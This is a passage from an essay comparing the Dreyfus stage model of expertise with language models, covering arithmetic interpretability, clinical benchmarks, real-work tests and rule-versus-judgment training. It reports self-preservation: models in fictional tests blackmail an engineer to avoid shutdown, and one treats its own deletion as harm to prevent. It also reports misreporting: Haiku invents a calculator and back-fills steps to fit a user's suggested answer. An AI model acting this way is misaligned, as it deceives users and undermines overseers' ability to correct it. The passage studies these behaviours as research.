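The method leaves a lot unexplained. The replacement model doesn't reproduce Haiku exactly, and nobody can interpret the differences. The researchers took Haiku's attention patterns as given, and they don't know how it recognizes that a citation calls for addition. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried and published successful cases. Haiku could have a carrying step that they missed, though the two paths are enough to produce 95 without one.

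### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already found something similar in four openly available models, including two sizes of Llama 3. They studied individual neurons and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to explain most of the models' arithmetic. Most of these neurons responded to simple patterns. For 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every answer in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even. Together, the neurons give 158 the highest score, although no single neuron picks it out. The team calls this a "bag of heuristics".

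They sorted 91% of the important neurons into these types, although a neuron needed only a little over 60% overlap with a pattern to count. Disabling neurons provided better evidence. For each problem, they predicted which neurons should matter from the numbers alone, and disabling those neurons reduced accuracy much more than disabling the same number of others. The heuristics also help explain mistakes. When Llama got a problem wrong, many relevant neurons were active, but their combined contribution to the right answer was slightly weaker than when it got a problem right.

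The team then followed one of the models, Pythia, through training from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The heuristics accumulated gradually, and the team found no sign that they had replaced another method. This differs from grokking, where a general procedure replaces memorized answers, and it counts against the stage models' third claim, that changes are in kind rather than degree. But the team started with the earliest checkpoint that was good at arithmetic, so it could have missed a cruder, earlier method.

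Later work found more structure in these heuristics. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix and add them by combining angles, much as the small network did in modular addition. A position on a helix can encode both a number's place in a repeating cycle, such as its last digit, and its approximate size. The heuristics and the helix may therefore be two descriptions of the same computation. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes Llama 3.1 8B using its addition mechanism for dates. To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

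### Looking for the carry

If Haiku's explanation were right, researchers should be able to find a carry inside a model and change it. *MIB* (2025), a set of tests for methods of this kind, includes an attempt on Llama. The researchers replaced some of the model's activity during one sum with activity from another. The method seemed to find the carry when they chose pairs in which only one sum needed a carry, but in those pairs the tens digit of the answer always changed along with the carry. When they chose the second sum at random, the method failed completely.

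In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) found a similar result with Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Probes could read the carries from the model's activity, as *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) had found in a Llama model. But the best attempt to switch a carry on or off produced the expected answer in only 12.5% of 64 pairs of problems. The carry may be spread out in a way these methods don't capture, or the model may not use a separate carry at all.

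Longer sums suggest a third possibility. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had the model Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. A pupil works from right to left, but the model writes the leftmost digit first, so it needs each carry before it has written the digits that produce it. Wen's team define a quantity that they call the carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

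Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ is the sum in the column after that, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds digits add up to 5, the tens to 14 and the units to 11. For the hundreds column, Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The carry is the whole-number part, 1, so the first digit of the answer is 5 + 1 = 6.

The model's internal activity varied smoothly with Φ rather than jumping from one whole-number carry to the next. The team proposes that the model makes a slightly noisy estimate of Φ and then rounds it down. If the true value is 0.98 and the estimate is 1.01, the model wrongly adds a carry, making the digit one too high. This would explain why models so often miss by exactly one. The result also corrects the simpler picture from Haiku, since models adding long numbers do seem to track something like a carry. But "carried the 1" would still be a poor description,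 because what they track is a running estimate.

### Rules left behind and rules never used

The stage models' fifth claim is that experts cannot state their rules. In *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus illustrate this with Plato's story of Euthyphro, a prophet who claims to know which acts are pious but can only give examples when Socrates asks for his rule. They think an expert who has to name a rule anyway "is forced to remember rules he no longer uses".

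Haiku's answer looks like a case of this, since it explains a fast response with a schoolbook rule. But an adult who adds at a glance probably once carried ones on paper, and there is no evidence that Haiku's fast method grew out of the rule it gives. Its training text contained many explanations of carrying, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain sums by imitating them. It learned to do sums through a separate effect of training. Its answer therefore doesn't show that it went through a rule-following stage.

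People who go back to acting on their old rules become halting and clumsy, according to *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992). Language models, by contrast, often do better when they go back to the rule. After reinforcement learning, for example, Olmo 3 was 6.2 percentage points more accurate when it wrote out its steps than when it gave only the answer, counting only problems it finished both ways.

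The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people invent explanations too. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites them as a warning to anyone who studies self-reports. A person who explains a choice may also be repeating a plausible reason that played no part in it, so Haiku's mistake doesn't reveal a defect peculiar to machines. But this makes human self-reports less trustworthy without making Haiku's more so. That is also a problem for the Dreyfus brothers, whose model of skill relies heavily on human self-reports.

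Haiku's explanation is useful for checking the answer, because carrying the 1 is a valid way to show that 36 + 59 = 95. It doesn't help predict the model's mistakes, since correct carrying works for numbers of any length, while a noisy estimate fails when Φ is close to a whole number. Judgment includes being able to assess why an answer is right, and a model might do that well while being wrong about how it reached the answer.

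### When the account matches the computation

Haiku explained its sum after answering. Steps that a model writes before its answer are sometimes part of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples. Asked for the square root of 0.64, Haiku wrote that it was working from the square root of 64, and its features showed that it was. Asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly, it claimed to have used a calculator that it didn't have. In the third example, it had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. Haiku worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the steps changed to match, but Haiku got the square root right whatever the user suggested.

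Three chosen examples cannot show how often each kind occurs. Dalton's study of Olmo 3 is more systematic, and it suggests that training can make written steps more useful. Dalton compared three copies of the model from post-training, taken after it had learned from example answers, after further training on preferred answers, and after reinforcement learning. All three got more sums right when they received steps written by the final copy.

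Dalton then stopped the models from attending to particular lines of their reasoning. Blocking the line that used a carry did little more damage than blocking a random line, perhaps because the carry was still available in the line before. Blocking both lines changed the relevant digit more often than blocking a random pair, at least in the copy trained with reinforcement learning. So the model was relying on the carries it had written down. The intervention also disturbed other digits, so the carry's value may not account for the whole effect.

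Models can sometimes describe decisions accurately without writing out any steps. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) had two OpenAI models make choices on behalf of characters, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. The researchers estimated from 100 choices per character how much weight a model gave to each attribute, then asked the model to state those weights. They also trained the models to report weights for other characters and tested them again:

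| Model | Correlation before training | Correlation after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.40 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.46 means that the reports accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the actual weights, and a correlation of 0.71 means that they accounted for about half. At 0.71 the reports were still far from complete, but they were much better than chance, and the improvement carried over to characters that the models had not practised on.

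Other apparent successes have simpler explanations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel re-examined experiments in which models had to predict labels based on their own internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, so the task required no self-knowledge. They also re-examined experiments in which models had to detect whether researchers had tampered with their activity, adding a condition that used the prompt to push the model towards a concept without any tampering. Four open models often reported tampering in this condition too. The models may have detected something unusual without identifying what it was.

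The cereal experiment holds up better, because the original study controlled for what a model could infer from the input. But by that study's own account, the models may have been reporting stored knowledge about themselves. A person can know that they always book the cheapest flight without observing how they make each choice.

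## Clinical and professional judgment in language models

Researchers can look inside a model for the schoolbook method of addition, but nobody has written down a comparable method for noticing that a patient is about to get worse. The nursing researcher Patricia Benner studied that kind of skill in 1984 using the Dreyfus stages. Rousse and Scapini sketch the contrast between novice and experienced nurses that her study describes in detail. A novice works through a checklist of vital-sign thresholds, medication times and charted symptoms. An experienced nurse notices a change in a patient's breathing, colour or mood and adjusts the care, often before the monitors register anything.

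Rousse and Scapini define judgment as attention to the particular case and not only to the pattern it fits, a definition that also draws on later work by Benner and two colleagues. Clinical cases therefore come closer than grammar or arithmetic to testing judgment as the stage models' defenders understand it. But most tests of language models present a case in writing. If the text says that the patient looks grey, somebody has already noticed it, and noticing such signs is much of what sets Benner's expert nurse apart.

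### Scoring a change of opinion

Medical schools can test part of clinical judgment with the script concordance test, in which examinees judge how a new piece of information should change an opinion about a case. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) explains how to write and score one.

Suppose a 45-year-old woman arrives at a hospital with sudden chest pain and shortness of breath. The test-taker is asked to consider a blood clot in the lung, and then learns that she returned from a long flight two days ago. The test-taker has to say whether this makes a clot much less likely (−2), less likely (−1), neither (0), more likely (+1) or much more likely (+2). A panel of experienced doctors has already answered the same question. Under the usual scoring, an answer earns the number of panel members who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer.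 With an invented panel of 15, the marks might be:

| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panel members who chose it | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Marks | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |

The textbook rule that long flights raise the risk of clots gives the direction of the change, but not how much the flight should matter for this woman, which most of the marks here depend on. The test also gives some credit for a minority opinion, which is appropriate when good doctors disagree. However, it measures agreement with experts, so someone who weighed the evidence better than the panel would lose marks. Test-takers also don't have to give reasons, although being able to assess why is part of judgment as defined at the start.

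### Language models against students and doctors

McCoy and colleagues turned this test into a benchmark for language models, which they described in the preprint *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* and published in the journal NEJM AI in 2025. It has 750 questions from ten collections, nine of them previously unreleased, so the models are unlikely to have seen most of the answers in training. For comparison, the team had results from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians, who are fully qualified. The preprint reports scores for four models:

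| Model | Score |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 63.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.8% |
| o1-preview | 58.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.4% |

These scores are much lower than the models' usual scores on multiple-choice medical exams. On several tests the models matched or outperformed students, but they did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. The published study covered ten models and found much the same, according to ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*.

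AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes the gap to overconfidence, and PC Med Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* describes models that changed their estimates too drastically. In the example above, that would mean answering +2 where most doctors answer +1, and losing two-thirds of the marks. This may not be a fault of clinical reasoning, because a model might interpret the evidence much as the doctors do but use the ends of the scale more often. Scoring the direction and size of each answer separately would help distinguish between these explanations.

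On the script concordance questions, o1-preview scored five points lower than GPT-4o, although it did better on other medical benchmarks and OpenAI had trained it to write out long reasoning before answering. The extra reasoning did not bring it closer to the experts, possibly because its training rewarded reaching a definite answer, whereas many of these questions call for a small adjustment or none.

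### Naming the illness and listing the possibilities

All four of those models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. Newer studies use different tests. Researchers at the Boston hospital network Mass General Brigham tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, on 29 standardized cases presented one step at a time. Medical Economics reports that the models named the right illness more than 90% of the time when they had complete information. But they failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of illnesses that could explain what is known so far. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest overall score, 64%, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest, 78%. Newer models generally did better than older ones.

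A study published in Science in April 2026 seems to contradict this. It tested o1, another of OpenAI's reasoning models, on 143 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, o1 listed the right diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique of the study by allenlimd, reports the results of an experiment with real emergency cases. The model's advantage was largest at triage, when it had the least information and was right 67% of the time, compared with 50–55% for two attending physicians. By the time patients were admitted, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The critique adds that five of the study's six experiments compared the model with doctors who had worked on different cases for earlier publications.

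The two studies probably disagree less than they appear to. The April study gave credit for including the right illness, while the Boston researchers wanted the list as a whole to be appropriate. A list can include the right illness and still be bad, for example because it omits a dangerous alternative that a careful doctor would want to rule out. Doctors also find triage hard, so a model could fall well short of a strict standard and still beat them. The quality of the whole list matters a great deal for judgment, because a doctor who hasn't thought of an alternative won't order the test for it.

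Even for a single decision, the result can depend on how much graders demand. *Large language models for complex decision-making in colorectal cancer with peritoneal metastases*, published in October 2026, tested ten current models on choosing the next step for patients whose cancer had spread within the abdomen. Between 49.1% and 63.0% of each model's answers counted as fully concordant, with no reliable differences between the models. When graders also marked answers down for omissions, the overall figure fell from 56.4% to 45.5%. The prompt had not explicitly asked for most of the omitted details and had limited the explanation to 50 words, so part of the apparent weakness came from what the researchers asked for.

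### MAI-DxO and step-by-step diagnosis

A real diagnosis also involves deciding what information to gather. Microsoft tested this in a study published in Science on October 22, 2026, and announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Its system, MAI-DxO, runs several AI agents that act like a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests, and propose and debate diagnoses, while the system weighs what each test is likely to reveal against its cost. Doctors worked through simulated cases the same way, step by step.

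Park Jeong-min's report for the Korean news site iNews24 (2026) gives the results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors with reference materials | Doctors without them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On more typical cases, from American emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%.

The extra column matters because an earlier version of the study put the doctors at a much greater disadvantage. In 2025, Microsoft reported 85% for MAI-DxO and 19.9% for 21 doctors. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that the doctors were not allowed to use search engines, textbooks or colleagues. Letting doctors look things up narrowed the gap, but most of it remained.

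The doctors in the study were all generalists, but in a hospital, specialists or a team would usually handle cases this hard. The comparison therefore shows that MAI-DxO beats a generalist working alone, but not how it compares with those specialists or teams. The emergency cases are better evidence because generalists see many such patients, and the system still led by 33 points on them.

The simulation also ended with a diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that it didn't show whether patients would have been better off. Clinical judgment includes decisions that a correct diagnosis doesn't settle, such as when to wait, when a treatment would do more harm than the illness, and when a patient's wishes should override the usual plan. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center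 in Boston.

MAI-DxO works by explicit proposal, argument and checking, which is nearly the opposite of how the expert works in the Dreyfus model. It still beat doctors with years of practice. According to the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026), the study's data show that much of the gain came from better underlying models, with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 doing best, and that the panel arrangement added to it.

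### Research work at Epoch AI

Medical cases come with a question and usually a confirmed answer, but much professional work has neither. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work, using the standards it applies to its staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, held in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task and no human help.

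Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements on Epoch's marking scheme. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, caution that this score means a failed task rather than two-thirds of a finished one, since the missed requirements may be the hard ones. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgment.

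The models could do the component tasks, but they didn't recognize which results to distrust or which details to leave out. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic, it had many examples of Epoch's style to follow, but it crammed in so much information that the chart no longer communicated its point. Epoch's own designer produced a simple chart.

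The models improved quickly. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the standard of a contractor at analysing a data centre, but none of the six models in that round met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

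Eleven tasks at one organization is a small sample, and some of the standards reflect that organization's taste. New employees also get comments on a first draft, which the models in the October round did not. But an experienced researcher anywhere would look for a fault in the set-up if a fifth of the runs came back empty, so the organization's taste can't explain the failure to do so.

### A profile from several stages

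The models' trouble with selection resembles the second stage of the 1980 Dreyfus model, in which learners give every pattern the same weight. A cluttered chart is roughly what such a learner would produce. Rousse and Scapini write that expert intuition has a "diagnostic edge", an immediate sense that something has started to go wrong. GPT-6 Astra showed no sign of this sense when the empty results came back. Rousse and Scapini also call the ability to tell excellent work from merely adequate work discernment, which the models lacked when they preferred their own output.

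But second-stage learners don't diagnose 83% of the hardest cases in a leading medical journal, and they don't write code to a professional standard. In Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick describes Fable 5.2 as often working at the level of a human expert while falling well behind people in parts of many tasks. He adds that the gaps no longer consist of simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. (Errors on easy questions, which earlier models made often, are a separate kind of unevenness.)

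A defender of the stage models could reply that stages belong to particular skills. A surgeon may be a novice at chess, and Kahneman and Klein found that professionals can be skilled at one task and unskilled at a closely related one. On this view, GPT-6 Astra is an expert programmer and an advanced beginner at designing experiments. This is a fair reply, but it makes the stage models much less useful. In people, the two skills tend to grow together, because researchers learn which results to distrust partly by running many experiments and finding their own mistakes. An employer can therefore expect a person who produces fluent analysis to have some sense of what matters, but fluent analysis from a language model is weak evidence of that sense.

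The stage models also link how well people perform to how they reach a judgment. Someone who has to work through the possibilities should do worse than someone who sees at once what is going on. MAI-DxO doesn't fit this pattern, because it deliberates at length and outperforms experienced doctors at diagnosis. So "several stages at once" is a better description than any single stage, but the stages may just be the wrong scale.

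The type of task is a simpler explanation for the profile. The models do best on tasks with checkable answers, such as making a final diagnosis or writing a working program, and less well on tasks that require deciding what is worth including. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition, valid cues and prompt, clear feedback, would predict a similar pattern in people. Checkable answers are also the easiest to reward in reinforcement learning, which fits the pattern. None of these studies varied the models' training, so this explanation of the cause remains a guess.

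They couldn't have shown how the models acquired their skills either, because they tested only finished models, as most scaling studies do. McCoy's comparison with students, residents and attending physicians has the same limit, because each group contained different people. Researchers could study acquisition more directly by giving script concordance questions to checkpoints saved during training. If a model learned early which way a new fact should move an opinion, and only much later how far, researchers could compare that sequence with a trainee's.

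## Training for conduct by rules and by judgment

Developers can't fully control how a model learns to diagnose an illness, but they must decide whether to teach it conduct by training it to follow stated rules or by trying to give it enough understanding to judge each case. Anyone who trains people faces a similar choice. In the Dreyfus model, instructors start with rules, and judgment comes with experience. Anthropic and OpenAI have published different approaches for their models, and researchers have begun to test what models learn from each kind of training.

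### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and the company uses it in training. It covers the arguments for guiding conduct by rules and by judgment, then states which approach Anthropic chose.

Clear rules let people know in advance what a model should do and recognize when it has done something else. People don't have to trust the model's good sense, and users have a harder time talking it into causing harm. Askell and her co-authors think rules make most sense when mistakes would be severe, when the model's judgment may not be robust, or when flexibility would invite manipulation. Rules can also settle questions that broad values leave open. Researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog identified several values, including business effectiveness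 and social equity, on which developers could give models more specific guidance.

One argument for judgment is that a rule can defeat its own purpose in situations nobody foresaw, while a model with good judgment can weigh considerations that no one thought to rank. The constitution also argues that a narrow rule may teach a model more than its developers intended. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help when a user discusses emotions, even when this isn't in the user's interest, might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the person it is talking to. That trait could affect many other conversations.

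Anthropic generally prefers judgment to rules, and it tries to explain the rules it keeps. It wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out such rules for itself. Anthropic compares this to trusting experienced senior professionals to use their judgment instead of a rigid checklist. It also cares more about ethical practice than ethical theory. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* quotes the observation that many people with little interest in moral theory handle real ethical situations wisely, which is close to how the Dreyfus brothers describe experts.

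A few fixed rules, called hard constraints, remain. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) gives the example of a ban on helping with biological weapons, and Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) mentions a requirement not to "kill or disempower" humanity. Anthropic also wants Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even when Claude is confident in its reasons. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, notes that even the broad principles come with worked examples and ranked priorities.

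Anthropic has kept to this approach. In October 2026, Amanda Askell, the constitution's main author, told Claire Valentine that developers should at least teach models to be good the way we teach people (*Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, 2026). She described the constitution's aim as good judgment in difficult cases. Anthropic's website calls the constitution the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude.

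### OpenAI's deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches a model the text of the company's safety policies and trains it to reason about them before answering. It has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. For each of many test requests, it puts the relevant policy in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, and a second model that can see the policy filters out poor ones.
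3. OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples. The model now has to recall the policy by itself.
4. In reinforcement learning, a scoring model with access to the policy rewards good answers.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks, in a simple letter-substitution code, how to pay for a pornographic website without the police tracing the payment. The model decodes the request, detects the attempt to trick it, works through the policy on illegal behaviour and refuses.

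OpenAI compared o1, its first model trained this way, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It reports that o1 was better both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones that sound dangerous. Improving on both is useful because a model can easily improve on one by getting worse at the other. But unlike the other models, o1 also reasoned at length before answering, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from learning the policy.

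Of the training methods discussed so far, this one comes closest to giving a model an instructed rule. It resembles the first stage in Anderson's 1981 account, except that his learners stop consulting their instructions as they practise, while OpenAI rewards its model for using instructions well.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ less in method than their documents suggest. In 2024, OpenAI objected that earlier approaches, including one of Anthropic's, used written principles only to label training examples, so the model never learned the principles themselves. Anthropic now trains Claude on documents about its constitution. The companies still differ in what they want a model to learn from the written principles. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) attribute some of the differences between Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, which describes how models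 should behave, to the choice between clear rules and cultivated judgment.

### Do reasons generalize better than rules?

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways of training this out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it chose to do harm, averaged over three tests:

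| Added training examples | Size in tokens | Harmful choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| The model refuses to do harm in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| It refuses and discusses its ethical reasons | 29 million | About 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| It advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

All the examples in the second and third rows show a refusal, so the model learned surprisingly little from good behaviour alone. But the reasons in the better examples may not account for the whole difference. The team got those examples by temporarily instructing the model to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, so its answers may also have been more careful in other ways.

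The advice examples are better evidence that the model learned something general, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The model trained on them also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. But ordinary advice was not enough, as the rate of harmful choices was 19% when the team left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution.

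Li and colleagues directly compared giving reasons with giving more detailed rules, which the work above did not do. They used midtraining, a phase between pretraining and post-training in which a model reads documents about how it should behave. They wrote three versions of a specification with the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added explanations, and the third instead added subrules, using about as much text as the explanations. They trained models on equal amounts of material from each version and tested them as company email agents that discover they may be replaced.

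Adding subrules and adding explanations both reduced harmful behaviour, but explanations were better at preventing models from twisting a safety rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, the rate of this failure was 20% with rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In the newer Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. In an example from The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, a model treats its own deletion as the kind of irreversible action that a rule requires it to prevent. That argument is harder to make if the model knows the rule's purpose. The same article also reports that specific guidance worked better than general principles such as "behave like an ethical human".

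Li's team also compared midtraining with a version of OpenAI's method. The figures show how often the models behaved harmfully:

| Model | Before training | OpenAI-style training | Midtraining and examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The comparison left out OpenAI's reinforcement learning, so it did not test the full method. With up to 80,000 examples, the OpenAI-style training also caught up on Qwen3-32B, and both approaches brought harmful behaviour close to zero. Midtraining may mainly reduce the number of examples needed to get the same result.

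### When examples contradict the documents

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They trained models to choose crews for trading ships in an invented world. Some models first read 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter with seven clauses. All the models then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. When the charter and price later conflicted, a model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time. The team then repeated the training with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed so that the correct answer was the cheaper crew instead of the charter's choice. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time.

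Those 164 examples were the only ones that showed which motive should take priority, which partly explains the drop. Still, a few clear cases outweighed a very large amount of description. In conversation, the model endorsed the charter about as often as before, so it could state rules that it didn't act on. The stage models describe the opposite pattern in experts, who act well but cannot state their rules.

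Baines's team also tested whether a model would follow rules it had only read about. They gave it examples of five clauses but not of the other two. On those two, midtraining raised the rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gains shrank when the team also replaced the documents' demonstrations of these clauses with descriptions. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* similarly reports that example conversations gave Gemini 3 Flash traits that held up in new settings.

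Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect of midtraining. After training on examples, one model that had read about the charter followed it 34% more than a model that had not, but after reinforcement learning without written reasoning the difference was only 8%. With written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still chose the cheaper crew. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of reading about the constitution survived reinforcement learning, probably because their rewards targeted harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, while Baines's rewards favoured neither motive.

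Together, these experiments support teaching reasons along with examples. They give much less support to the idea that a model will work out the right conduct from reasons alone. Most of them test only one kind of dilemma or one invented task. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes a broader design, in which researchers train models on one value at a time and measure how far each carries over to many others.

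### The letter and the spirit of a rule

To judge when a rule should be set aside, a model has to distinguish the rule's wording from its purpose. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026; first posted March 2025) tested this distinction with short stories. In one, a restaurant bans dogs so that pets won't disturb the customers. A blind man who enters with a well-trained guide dog violates the rule's wording but not its purpose. A customer with a naughty monkey does the reverse. Participants rated how far they agreed that each person had broken the rule.

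The researchers gave these stories, or new ones with the same structure, to 115 people and four models. The new stories did not exist when the models were trained, so the models could not have memorized the answers. People and models both took the letter and the purpose into account. To the researchers' surprise, people gave the letter slightly less weight in the new stories, and so did all four models. In a second set of models, the typical correlation with people's average ratings was about 0.91.

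The team then varied how much five newer models reasoned before answering, with 60 sets of responses at each of three levels of effort. They detected no change in the verdicts of three models, including GPT-5.5. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the letter of the rule somewhat less weight as effort increased, and GPT-OSS also shifted towards purpose. In an earlier study, by contrast, people gave the letter more weight when they had to wait 15 seconds than when they had to answer within four seconds.

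Nunes and colleagues conclude that models usually apply rules fluently, without needing to reason step by step. That would fit the Dreyfus picture of expertise, but the test of deliberation is weak because raising the effort setting may often have added little deliberation. In a small follow-up, Claude Sonnet 5 produced visible reasoning for only 3 of 24 answers at the highest effort setting. When models did write out their reasoning, they tended to discuss the letter of the rule and seldom mentioned its purpose, even though purpose clearly affected their verdicts.

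The study also covered only whether someone had broken a rule, while a judge or manager must then decide what to do about it. And a model's verdict isn't right just because ordinary people agree with it. Still, the study is good evidence that a model can respond to a rule's purpose in a case it has never seen.

### Learning the cases before the rules

Instructors give novices rules because novices have little experience of the task. Developers give a language model rules after pretraining it on a vast number of cases, including many in which people apply rules, bend them or argue about what they mean. These rules serve to select among patterns the model has already learned, and sometimes to correct them, rather than to substitute for experience.

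In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, two models learned the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One had read documents that explained these preferences by affordability, the other by a liking for American things. The model that read about affordability then preferred cheaper art and transport, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics. Both values were presumably familiar from pretraining, and the documents affected which one each model connected to its cheese preferences.

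Correction is harder. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved partly because its safety training didn't cover situations where it acted as an agent, so it fell back on what it had learned from science fiction about how AIs behave. It did more harm when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. In a later experiment, the team combined documents about the constitution, which supplied better rules, with stories about admirable AIs, which supplied better cases. The combination cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

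Behaviour that a model learns late in training may also be easier to lose. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites research in which further training quickly erased behaviour from earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour from pretraining was far more robust. This loss differs from what happens in a human expert, whose first rules fade because experience has replaced them.

Midtraining teaches the rules earlier, but the model has still seen most of the cases by then. A commenter on the forum version of *Model spec midtraining* argued that a model should learn its specification before it has any concept of itself, because otherwise it might only pretend to accept it. One of the researchers replied that they normally train in this order, although their tests of harmful behaviour used models that had already learned to act as assistants.

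The comparison with senior professionals has a related weakness. We trust experienced doctors partly because they have made many decisions under supervision and learned how those turned out. A pretrained model has mostly read about other people's decisions. Post-training does give it practice and feedback, but the quality of the feedback depends on the quality of the scoring. An article in Lawfare objects more broadly that describing the training as raising a good person distorts what the model is as much as it clarifies it. Anthropic's defence is that Claude's reasoning will draw on human concepts anyway, since it learned from human text.

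None of these experiments put the rules first, as an instructor would. Doing so from the start of training may not be possible, because a network with random weights has to learn language from examples before it can interpret a rule.

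## The cases compared, and the Dreyfus brothers' 1992 prediction

The Dreyfus brothers applied their stage model to neural networks in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992). They argued that a network that learns only from cases cannot be relied on to generalize as people do. To do so, they said, it would have to progress, like a human learner, "from rules and facts to wholistic responses". This goes further than their 1980 report, which said that rules come first only for learners who have an instructor.

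### Four accounts of expertise

The 1992 paper asks how surgeons, teachers and managers cope with situations that resemble earlier ones without repeating them. It compares four answers:

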